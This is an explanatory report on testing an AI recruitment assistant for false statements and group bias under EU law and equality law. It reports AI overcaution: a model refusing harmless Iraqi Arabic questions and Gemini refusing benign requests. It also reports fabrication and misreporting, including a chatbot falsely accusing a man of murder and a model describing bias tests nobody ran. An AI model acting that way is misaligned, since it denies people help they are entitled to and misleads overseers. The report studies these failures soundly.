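Lowering the pass mark for one group is easy to program and can produce any selection rate the employer wants, but it can be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An assistant's score could well count as the result of such a test.

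EU law allows limited positive action. In its 1995 *Kalanke* judgment, the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the rule let employers consider each man's individual circumstances. A fixed five-point bonus for everyone in a group does not allow this.

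It is much safer to change a criterion for everyone, for example by dropping the deduction for career breaks for men and women alike.

### Using data on ethnicity and health

To calculate error rates for each group, the employer has to know which group each person belongs to. The GDPR classes data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special category data and forbids its use, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so error rates by sex or age are easier to calculate.

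The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. This article permits the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An older rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the new article also covers deployers, as well as providers of other systems and models.

The employer may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit their reuse, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document who has access, and prevent other parties from accessing them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them. Denying other parties access could make it hard to use an outside auditor, and after deletion the employer may need to collect new data for the next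 test.

The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. For this employer, Article 10 imposes that duty from December 2027.

The main privacy objection is that a file of applicants' origins and illnesses can leak or be used to discriminate against them. Applicants who want the job may also feel unable to refuse to provide this information. According to the National Law Review, the European data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that the use of such data be clearly limited in scope, strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards. The regulation justifies this use on the grounds that detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

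That answer is convincing for indirect discrimination, which an employer can't find by swapping names on applications. It is weak where a paired test with invented names would be enough, and in those cases the first condition already rules out using real people's data. A sensible employer would start with paired tests, then ask applicants for sensitive data on a voluntary form that recruiters and the assistant never see. The data will be incomplete, and people who fear discrimination may be the least likely to provide it. Under Article 4a, the employer may use the data to discover that a criterion harms one group, but equality law still determines whether the employer may treat that group's scores differently.

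### Taking the decision away from the model

If the gap persists, the employer can stop using the scores. The assistant could still extract dates and licences, and recruiters would read the applications and decide. At six minutes each and €36 an hour, the recruiters' review would cost €3.60 per application, or €3,600 for a thousand.

This removes the model's bias from the decision only if the model's summaries aren't biased too, so recruiters should read the original application first. Recruiters may also be biased. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which applications with White names received responses 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That gap is wider than those Gao and colleagues found when they tested several recent models. The employer should therefore calculate selection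 rates for its recruiters' decisions too, and compare them with the assistant's before assuming the change has helped.

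## Checking that one repair does not cause another failure

So far the employer has tested for false statements and unequal scores separately. But every repair changes the same assistant, so reducing one failure can cause another. For example, an assistant that declines every question it is unsure about will make fewer false statements, but it may turn away Polish speakers much more often than English speakers. Neither an overall error rate nor a paired test of applicants' names will reveal this.

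### Errors by language and dialect

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had just published in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots could search the web. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% correct answers, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

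The chatbots handled Hindi well but often found the wrong sources. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong source or missed the relevant content. Accuracy without search was only 51–61%, so turning it off would not help, but search benefits some groups less than others. The employer could have the same problem if its search program matched Polish questions to an outdated Polish translation of the handbook.

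Retrieval may also slant answers, because a Hindi speaker who gets local news through English sources also gets those sources' judgment of what matters. This is conjecture, since Suzgun and colleagues counted wrong details and didn't measure slant.

Other studies also found that performance varied by language, dialect and age. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and found higher hallucination rates in the languages with less training text, particularly Icelandic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined AI agents that handled retail tasks in the United States. Among people aged 35 to 54, the agents' success rate was nearly 12 percentage points lower for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. An employer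 that tested dialect and age separately could miss how badly the assistant served older people who speak a dialect.

Some reported language gaps have other causes, such as differences between the tests. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 models and reported that most scored 14–18 points lower in Iraqi Arabic than in standard Arabic. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100 in standard Arabic and 84.4 in Iraqi. But only the Iraqi score includes extracting details from official letters, on which Astra scored 53.7. Its average on the other Iraqi tests must have been above 99, so the extra task explains nearly all of its gap. The employer should ask the same questions in every language before comparing scores.

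Despite this caveat, there is good evidence that models make false statements more often in some languages than in others. The size of the gap varies too much between models for the employer to assume a figure.

### Abstentions by language and dialect

A confidence threshold can also affect languages unequally. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* with 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. Models from three companies had to identify what the user wanted. The system handled a request automatically if the model's confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise passed it to a person.

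With this threshold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. All three models handled fewer requests in each of the other 50 languages than in English. GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised one question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but the system handled only the English version because the model's confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

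The share of requests that a model gets right but the system still withholds is

$$\text{right but withheld} = \text{accuracy} - \text{share handled} \times (1 - \text{error rate among those handled})$$

For English this is 0.78 − 0.59 × (1 − 0.051), or about 22%. For Swahili it is 32%.

Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate in all of them, but the models still handled 17–19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language. At the 0.9 threshold, translating every request into English first cut English's average lead from 9–12 points to about 1 among requests that a model got right in both languages. But English stayed ahead when every language had the same 5% error target.

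A confidence threshold works only if a model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured this for seven open models on school and university questions in English and 16 African languages. A random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 82% of the time in English, but only 60% of the time in the African languages, where chance would be 50%. To make no more errors than in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. They could have answered about half if every right answer had ranked above every wrong one in confidence.

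Calibration didn't solve this. Grimbly adjusted the confidence scores to closely match how often the models were right, but the answers stayed in the same order when ranked by confidence, so the models could answer no more questions than before. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the employer shouldn't expect figures this bad from a leading model. But together with Yao and colleagues' results, these figures are strong evidence that a threshold set in English may not suit other languages.

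Safety checks can also block harmless answers. In *Mizan*, Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of the 50 questions that tested comprehension of Iraqi Arabic, including one about the everyday word for "now". Anthropic's system classified such questions as a cybersecurity risk. The model refused no questions in standard Arabic, and none of the other 26 models refused any question.

Older models sometimes refused questions depending on who was asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added short biographies to test questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. The biographies were mostly AI-written and probably exaggerated. In *HealMed* (2026), which asked medical questions in nine languages, newer models rarely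 refused outright. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, while the older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu. For most questions, the employer's own threshold is therefore likely to matter more than the model's refusals.

### A joint test

The employer can check both problems with one set of questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test questions are in English and 100 are in other languages, and the assistant gets 2% of the English questions and 11% of the others wrong. That makes 18 + 11 = 29 errors, or 2.9%, just within the employer's limit of 3%.

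Yet applicants who write in other languages get a false answer more than five times as often. The overall result also depends on the share of questions in those languages, and the same assistant would fail if that share were more than a ninth.

The employer now raises the confidence threshold:

| Questions | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in English | Old | 837 (93%) | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) |
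| 900 in English | New | 801 (89%) | 9 (1%) | 90 (10%) |
| 100 in other languages | Old | 69 (69%) | 11 (11%) | 20 (20%) |
| 100 in other languages | New | 51 (51%) | 4 (4%) | 45 (45%) |
| All 1,000 | Old | 906 (90.6%) | 29 (2.9%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| All 1,000 | New | 852 (85.2%) | 13 (1.3%) | 135 (13.5%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, and the gap in error rates between the groups shrinks from 9 points to 3. If a right answer earns the company €2 and a wrong one costs it €40, the net value per 1,000 questions rises from €652 to €1,184. But almost half of the questions in other languages now get no answer.

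It may also have become a legal problem. Language is closely linked to ethnic origin, so a threshold that shuts out Polish speakers could be indirect discrimination.

Abstention does much less harm if a person answers instead. A recruiter would need about two and a half hours to answer the 45 unanswered questions in other languages, at a little over three minutes each, and would have to read those languages and reply before the vacancy closes. If the assistant only tells applicants to phone an English-speaking office, the employer should count the question as unanswered.

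A sample of 100 answers is too small to justify approving the new threshold. With 4 errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The figure for other languages is also an average, and the rate may differ between languages. The original 11 errors might be 3 in 60 Polish questions (5%) and 8 in 40 Turkish ones (20%). The employer should test several hundred questions in each main language, then weight the results by actual use to get the overall rate.

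### When repairing bias creates falsehoods

In the best-known case, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. A repair meant to prevent stereotypes therefore led to both false images and needless refusals.

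*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured the same effect in other image generators of the time. Instructions to show diverse people increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and 63.8% of those cases, or about 35% of all cases, became less factually accurate. A similar instruction could distort the recruitment assistant's summaries. If the employer told the assistant to describe men and women as equally experienced, it might invent experience for whichever applicant had less. The evidence for images is good, but extending it to summaries is conjecture.

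The effect of a repair also depends on the model. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested prompts on five models that judged how urgently emergency patients needed care. A prompt against bias reduced the gap between women and men from 2.1 to 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, with no loss of accuracy. The same kind of prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 Nano's decision changed with the patient's gender from 9.9% to 38.1%. Hiding patients' names, ages and genders lowered Nemotron 3 Super's accuracy score from 0.436 to 0.208, where 1 is perfect. Hiding age may have removed medical information the model needed.

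Edits to a model's internals can have similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* found that methods aimed at one kind of bias often made small models less coherent, meaning that they more often preferred a sentence unrelated to the context. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that editing three small models to reduce hallucination also changed their political leaning, with shifts ranging from 25% rightward to 28% leftward.

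But reducing bias doesn't always lower accuracy. The method in *Fairness Mediator* (2025) reduced bias with almost no effect on a broad knowledge test, while the most effective rival method lowered accuracy by 1.83%. The employer therefore can't know in advance whether reducing bias will make a model less accurate.

### Two links that rest mainly on reasoning

An invented detail about a person could bias a decision about them. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy* that when a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely told him he had murdered his children. If the assistant's summary falsely said that an employer had fired an applicant for theft, a recruiter would be unlikely to ignore it. It is less clear whether models invent such details more often about some groups, and how much the details change scores.

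The employer can test both. It could count the invented details in summaries of the same applications under different names. It could then add a false dismissal to 200 accurate summaries and have the assistant score the applicants again from the summaries. Suppose the false dismissal lowers scores by 15 points on average, and such details appear in 3% of one group's summaries and 1% of the other's. The average score gap would be only 0.3 points, which a test of averages could easily miss, but the few applicants affected could lose their interviews.

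Deleting records to protect privacy can make errors harder to find. Suppose an applicant complains that the assistant promised her childcare money, but the employer has already deleted the conversation. The employer can't tell whether the model invented the promise or the search program fetched an old document. If the employer has also deleted all records of which language each applicant used, it can't check whether Polish speakers get more false answers than other applicants.

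No study here measured the harm from such deletion, but *Mizan* shows why the records matter. From its scores alone, Claude Fable 5 seemed to understand Iraqi Arabic poorly. The records of each answer showed that it had refused certain questions and understood nearly all the rest. Retraining it on Iraqi Arabic might not have reduced the refusals. The employer could remove names and contact details but keep the question, its language, the fetched passages, the answer and the reason for any abstention. Free text can still identify someone, so the employer should also limit access and set a deletion date.

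### Whether a focus on accuracy misleads

Li, Yi and Chen argue that regulators and companies rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a system less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors are more dangerous. They point out that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% makes it hard for users to know which answers to doubt.

They also argue that accuracy measures miss harm from statements that aren't false. A chatbot can steer people by choosing which facts to stress, or by recommending a real product at a suspicious moment. They fear that, over time, reliance on accurate systems could narrow the range of opinions, weaken people's critical thinking, and sort people into groups by increasingly precise guesses about them. They think EU law misses much of this because the AI Act requires accuracy only from high-risk systems and the GDPR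 depends on someone being able to identify and correct an error. They want systems to express uncertainty and show competing views, and regulators to examine how systems affect users over time. They don't oppose better accuracy, and accept that it helps to identify plain factual errors.

Over-trust could plausibly cancel the benefit of a better model, but only if it were severe. Suppose 3% of summaries contain an invented detail and recruiters catch 70% of them, so 0.9% of summaries mislead someone. If a better model cuts the rate of invented details to 1%, the result would get worse only if recruiters caught fewer than 10% of them, which could happen if they stopped reading applications altogether. The employer can check whether recruiters still catch errors by occasionally inserting a known error into a summary and recording whether the recruiter notices, as long as it corrects the summary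 before anyone decides on the application.

The objection about true but misleading answers is stronger. If an applicant asks whether the company pays for childcare, "We support working parents" may be true and still leave her wrongly believing that it does. Graders should therefore check both whether each claim is right and what a reasonable applicant would conclude from the answer.

The evidence for the social harms is weaker. Li and colleagues cite a study in which writers who used AI produced more similar stories, and another in which people who wrote with AI showed weaker brain connectivity. Both studies compared people who used AI with people who didn't, so they don't show that a more accurate AI does more harm than a less accurate one. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, so an accuracy test could have caught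 some of that harm.

Accuracy also has the practical advantage that people can check it. An applicant can prove that a benefit doesn't exist, and a regulator can repeat a test. Li, Yi and Chen propose the goal of "epistemic integrity", but it has no agreed test, so a supplier could claim to meet it with little risk of being proved wrong. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover biased data and human oversight as well as accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen are right that one accuracy figure shouldn't decide whether a system is fit for use, but the remedy is to add other measures without giving accuracy less weight.

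### Approving a change

The employer should set minimum standards for each group before it compares averages. It might require that, in every main language, at most 5% of answers are wrong and at most 15% of questions get no answer from either the assistant or a recruiter. If no recruiter stepped in, both versions in the joint test would fail, the old one because of its 11% error rate in other languages and the new one because it left 45% of questions in those languages unanswered. The employer would have to find another repair despite the new version's higher net value, such as having a translator put the approved answers into Polish and Turkish.

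Limits like these are safer than requiring equal rates for all groups, because the employer could meet that requirement by making the English answers worse. However, if no version of the assistant meets the limits in a particular language, the employer may have to switch it off in that language and should then offer those applicants a recruiter.

After every change, the employer should rerun all the tests, including those that seem unrelated. For example, it should repeat the paired test of scores after installing a new search program, and check the summaries again for invented details after adding a new prompt against bias. It should also confirm that the chat window still shows applicants a notice that they are talking to a machine. Researchers have begun to test models this way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores the side effects of a change on eleven measures, including truthfulness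 and bias. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how changing one behaviour affects every other.

With this many measures, some will worsen by chance. The employer should repeat a surprising result on new questions before it rejects a repair, and should never hide the bad result in an average. If a model judge grades the answers, speakers of each language should check a sample of the grades, because the judge may also make more mistakes in Polish than in English.

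Every report should break down the results for each group into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with the number of questions behind each figure. A named manager who can stop the launch then decides whether to accept the remaining errors and gaps. This manager shouldn't be the developer who made the repair, and can't accept a gap that breaks equality law. The manager records the figures, the reasons, the date and when to review the decision. For the chat window, the head of recruitment might accept a 4% error rate in Polish for three months, on condition that a Polish-speaking recruiter takes every question the assistant declines and answers it within one working day.

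## Showing that legal requirements are met

The manager's written decision to accept an error rate can also be evidence that the employer obeys the law, if it connects each figure to a legal duty. The employer has to produce this evidence itself for the scores and summaries. The AI Act lets the provider of a recruitment system assess its own compliance and sign a declaration without approval from an outside body. But the provider must keep its documentation for ten years, and an authority can ask for it at any time.

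### From a duty to a test

Before an employer can test for "an appropriate level of accuracy", it has to choose something it can count, such as the share of summaries that contain a false qualification. It then needs a test, a limit, a record of the result and a person responsible for it.

The Act gives a little guidance on setting the limit. Recital 74, an explanatory note in the European Commission's online text of the Act, ties the required accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A limit that was acceptable in 2026 may therefore be too lax once comparable products do much better. Article 9 also requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing, so an employer that measures an error rate of 4% and then sets its limit at 5% has set it too late.

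The limits in this table are invented, except for the six months.

| Duty | What to measure | Test | Limit | Number in the law | Record and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Summaries with a false qualification | Recruiters check 1,000 summaries against the applications | Below 1% | None | Signed test report; head of recruitment |
| Bias (Article 10 and equality law) | Gap in shortlisting between names | 4,000 paired applications | Below 2 points | None | Report of every comparison; equality officer |
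| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Planted errors that recruiters catch | 100 errors, corrected before anyone decides | At least 80% | None | Results and training dates; recruiters' manager |
| Transparency (Articles 26 and 50) | Required notices that applicants can see | Daily automatic check of every page and letter | All of them | None, but the duty is yes or no | Dated screenshots; website manager |
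| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Scores the employer can trace | Staff reconstruct 50 old scores | All 50, from logs at least six months old | Six months' storage | Reconstruction report; head of IT |

Each limit also has to allow for chance. If the recruiters find 8 errors in 1,000 summaries, the rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could easily be above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, they can find at most 4 errors in a sample of that size. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail that test more than half the time, so the employer would need a larger sample for a good assistant to pass reliably.

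For bias, a limit of "no statistically significant gap" is easier to pass with a smaller test. Suppose the employer tests 100 pairs and ten decisions change, eight in favour of one name and two in favour of the other. The gap is 6 points, but chance could explain it, so the assistant would pass. A better limit requires the whole plausible range of the gap to stay below 2 points. If the employer tests 4,000 pairs and a tenth of the decisions change, the range extends about 1 point either side of the measured gap, so the assistant passes only if the measured gap is below about 1 point, though any remaining gap could still be unlawful.

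Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, separates the yes-or-no checks for Article 15 from those that need judgement, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use. The head of recruitment should therefore write down why the 1% limit is acceptable and what happens to applicants whose summaries contain a false qualification. At 3,000 applications a year, the limit would allow up to 30 such summaries.

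### The documents and what they contain

The risk management file comes first because it determines which tests the employer needs. For each risk, it describes who could be harmed and how badly, how likely the harm is, what the employer has done about it, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The file has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so one entry should deal with recruiters who reject everyone below 60 points without opening the applications. The employer has to update the file when it learns of new risks while the system is in use.

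The technical documentation explains the system to an outsider. Annex IV of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, lists what this documentation must contain. The employer must describe the system's version, how it used or modified a model from another company, its main design choices and its assumptions about the people affected. It must also report the characteristics of its test data, the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups, how it measured potentially discriminatory effects, and why those measures are suitable.

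Two items on this list are easy to overlook. The employer must record in the file any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, such as accepting slightly less accurate scores for a smaller gap between groups. The file must also include all test reports, not just the one from the final, successful test, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible.

The documentation should also state which data the assistant can reach. Kumar reports in *The FRIA is coming* that the governance teams he spoke with can usually describe their model, supplier and intended use, but are much less certain what the system can access once it is connected to other company systems. If the recruitment assistant's search program can open personnel files or managers' email, a former employee who reapplies could lose points because of an old complaint about her, and tests using only her job application would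 not reveal this.

Under Article 11, the employer has to write the technical documentation before it puts the system into service, and then keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.

The instructions for use are written for the deployer and cover the system's intended purpose, its declared accuracy, the circumstances in which it is less reliable, and how to interpret its output, oversee it and collect its logs. This employer is its own provider, so it is writing for its own recruiters. An instruction such as "The assistant often misreads foreign nursing licences, so open these applications whatever the score" would be much more useful to them than "Human oversight is essential."

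Logs are records that the system creates automatically. The Act requires them to cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specify which fields recruitment software must log. To trace a score, this employer needs to log at least the time, a reference to the application, the versions of the model and prompt, any passages the search fetched, the score, and the recruiter's decision. Recording whether the recruiter opened the application would also help.

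### What supports an accuracy claim

Suppose a supplier advertises fewer than one false statement per 100,000 summaries. Finding no errors in $n$ random outputs rules out error rates above about $3/n$, so the supplier would need to check about 300,000 random summaries and find no errors. At two minutes each, this would take people 10,000 hours. A model judge could do it faster, but its mistakes would be far more frequent than the errors it was looking for.

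A supplier who can't produce such a test has no good basis for the claim. The buyer should ask how many outputs the supplier checked, which version produced them, what counted as false and who did the grading. When OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders couldn't tell even how many outputs it had checked.

An advertised error rate depends on which errors are counted. A supplier could count only "severe" errors and let its own staff decide which ones are severe. If the summaries contain 500 false statements and the staff classify 499 as minor, the advertised rate falls by a factor of 500, although recruiters still see all 500 errors. This employer could mislead its own recruiters in the same way, so its instructions for use should give the rate for all false qualifications next to any figure for severe ones.

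### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A city council that used the same assistant would have to write one more document before it started, an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 specifies six parts. The council's entries might look like this:

| Required content | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the council will use the system | Scoring applications for office and care jobs before recruiters choose whom to invite |
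| Period and frequency of use | Two years, about 400 applications a month |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those with foreign qualifications or career breaks |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Lower scores for career breaks, which mainly affect women |
| Human oversight | Two trained recruiters, who read each application before they see its score |
| Measures if harm occurs | The head of personnel stops the scoring, and recruiters reassess everyone who complains |

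The European Commission published a draft template for this assessment on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the same six parts, and a separate explanatory notice covers who has to do an assessment and when. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. From 2 December 2027, when the duty starts, the council will have to complete the final template, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update its answers when something changes. The Commission also plans an online tool for filling in the template.

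The council can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one from the provider. This saves work, but copying the provider's list of affected people is risky because the provider doesn't know who applies for jobs in that city.

The council could answer all the right questions in a template and still judge the risks poorly. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. The ban on averages is sensible because if the council gave privacy and free expression 1 point each and non-discrimination 4, the average of 2 would make a severe risk of discrimination look mild. The ban on numerical scores shouldn't stop the council from using measurements, since a paired test is better evidence of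 likelihood than a committee's impression.

This method is not part of the legal template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for applicants to EU research programmes, likewise states that its advice is not official guidance.

The private employer is normally exempt from this duty, but it will probably have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because it systematically evaluates people and the results affect their chances of a job. Much of the content is the same as in a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the employer wants to go further, it can follow the five phases in ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide is mainly for public bodies, but any organisation can use it.

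### What a standard proves

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, any high-risk system following it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* sets out. An authority that disagrees then has to show what is wrong. The presumption doesn't extend to equality law. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must describe in its technical documentation how it met the requirements.

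EN 18286 is the only standard for high-risk systems known to have reached this stage so far. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and is the first standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the EU published its reference (Digital Policy Alert). A company could follow it fully, with named owners and regular reviews, and still have an assistant that gives unfair scores.

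The standards that could help with the assistant's scores are further behind. In July, drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were out for public consultation, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and their public consultation was due to start in September. For accuracy and robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, points to another draft, prEN 18229-2. AESIA's own guide is a non-binding substitute until the standards are ready. The finished standard is unlikely to set a single maximum error rate, since the same number could hardly suit both job applications and medical devices, but it could still help a great deal by specifying how providers measure accuracy.

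These technical committees will in practice decide some of what the law leaves open, so it matters who can follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). An applicant whose score depends on a rule about bias has an interest in knowing who wrote the rule and which objections they rejected.

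Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, which may reassure customers. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so certification brings no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It overlaps with EN 18286, so a certified company has probably done some of the work EN 18286 requires. The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, while EN 18286 is built around the duties in the Act.

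In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a generative AI profile that is closer to the daily work of testing. It lists 12 risks, including harmful bias and "confabulation" (its word for hallucination), and suggests about 200 actions to address them. The profile is voluntary, and following it does not lead to a certificate. It is most useful to this employer as a checklist for the risk management file, because it covers risks specific to text generation that a general management standard can miss.

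### Why a model's score is not enough

In 2024, two years before the first harmonised standard for the Act appeared, the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI and two research institutes tried to turn the Act into benchmarks. They derived 18 technical requirements from six broad principles, such as transparency and fairness, and matched existing language model tests to these requirements. The resulting test suite, COMPL-AI, gave each model scores between 0 and 1.

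The results are now mainly of historical interest. *EU AI Act Checker Reveals Big Tech's Compliance Pitfalls* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75, with Claude 3 Opus highest at 0.89. But the averages hid large weaknesses in discriminatory output, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the suite as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

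The step was useful because people had to say what a word like "fairness" would mean in a test. But the Act's accuracy and bias requirements for recruitment apply to the whole high-risk system, much of which lies outside the model.

Suppose a model scores job applicants from two groups, with an average of 62 points in the first and 60 in the second. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An employer that invites everyone with at least 60 points selects 58% of the first group and 50% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.86. A more popular employer, using the same model on similar applicants, sets the pass mark at 80. It selects 3.6% and 2.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.63. A benchmark of the model could not show this difference between the employers, because the pass mark is not part of the model.

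Badagi and colleagues make the same point about company software in general. A model that gets the highest score on a coding benchmark may still repeatedly break a financial company's internal formatting rules.

Other tools start from engineering practice instead of a model's score. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* takes a demonstration system and links its components to paragraphs of Article 15, such as measures against bias to the paragraph on resilience to errors. This gives developers a practical list of things to build, but a measure against bias can be present and not work, so the employer still needs the paired test.

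### Using a language model to check compliance

A language model can compare a long technical file with Annex IV in minutes and list what seems to be missing, but the employer may treat an incomplete list as complete. Suppose a file lacks four required items. If the model has an independent 80% chance of detecting each gap, it finds all four only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, an employer who fixes everything on the list still has an incomplete file.

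Tests on related tasks suggest this worry is realistic. On GDP.pdf, the benchmark of questions about long professional documents, the best model in September 2026 met every criterion on only a third of the tasks. That test did not measure legal compliance, but a compliance check also fails if it leaves out one important item. Asking the model about each item separately, and requiring a quotation from the file as proof, should help.

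Even a perfect reading of the file would not establish that its claims are true. If, according to the file, recruiters read every application before rejecting it, a model will probably mark the oversight requirement as met. But recruiters may have opened only one rejected application in five, and counting the opened applications in the logs would give better evidence of this than any language model's assessment.

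Having a model write the documents is riskier still. It could describe a bias test that nobody ran, as Deloitte's report cited nonexistent books, and the employer could then be fined for giving an authority misleading information. The person who signs a test report should therefore have seen the results it describes.

### Whether paperwork displaces safety work

Critics of the AI Act object that all this writing takes time away from making systems safer, and it does. If the file takes 200 hours, the same people could have graded 6,000 chat answers in that time. A small company may have only one person who understands the assistant, and that person can't improve the search program while describing it for a regulator. People also tend to fill in forms with stock phrases such as "appropriate measures are in place", from which a reader can't tell whether anyone took a measure.

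Without records, nobody can trace a failure. Suppose the scores of applicants with foreign degrees drop by six points in March. If the logs include the model version, the employer can see that the drop began when the supplier updated the model. It can then rerun the affected applications with the old version and contact the people who were wrongly rejected, whom it might otherwise be unable to identify.

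The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Supporters of required assessments can argue that people would learn how by doing them, while critics can answer that people who don't know how to assess a risk will fill in the form badly. FRA maintains that assessing rights leads to better-performing technology, but we would need separate evidence to know whether companies with more complete documentation have fewer failures.

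The objection applies most to long descriptions that someone writes just before an inspection, and least to records that the work produces anyway. A test report takes a few minutes once the test is done, and logs take almost no staff time once the developers have set them up. The employer can generate as much of the file as possible from its tests and logs, and write explanations only for decisions that involve judgement, such as why it chose a limit of 1%. Once a year, someone who didn't build the assistant could pick a rejected applicant and try to explain the decision from the file alone. If that person can't, the employer should find out which record is missing before adding more documentation.

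## Reviewing outputs and monitoring the system in use

Good records help the employer explain an error, but only after someone has found it. To find errors, a recruiter can check individual outputs before anyone acts on them, and the employer can watch for changes across the thousands of outputs that nobody checks.

### What a reviewer can catch

A reviewer can catch an error that is visible in a single output if she has the means to check it. When a summary says that an applicant holds a nursing licence and the application is open beside it, she can check the claim in seconds. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts her to look for the qualification that the summary left out. She can't detect a seven-point gap in scores between two names, since she sees each applicant under only one name. And if she reads only the applications that score above 60, she never sees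 the good candidates whom the assistant scored too low.

### How often people follow wrong advice

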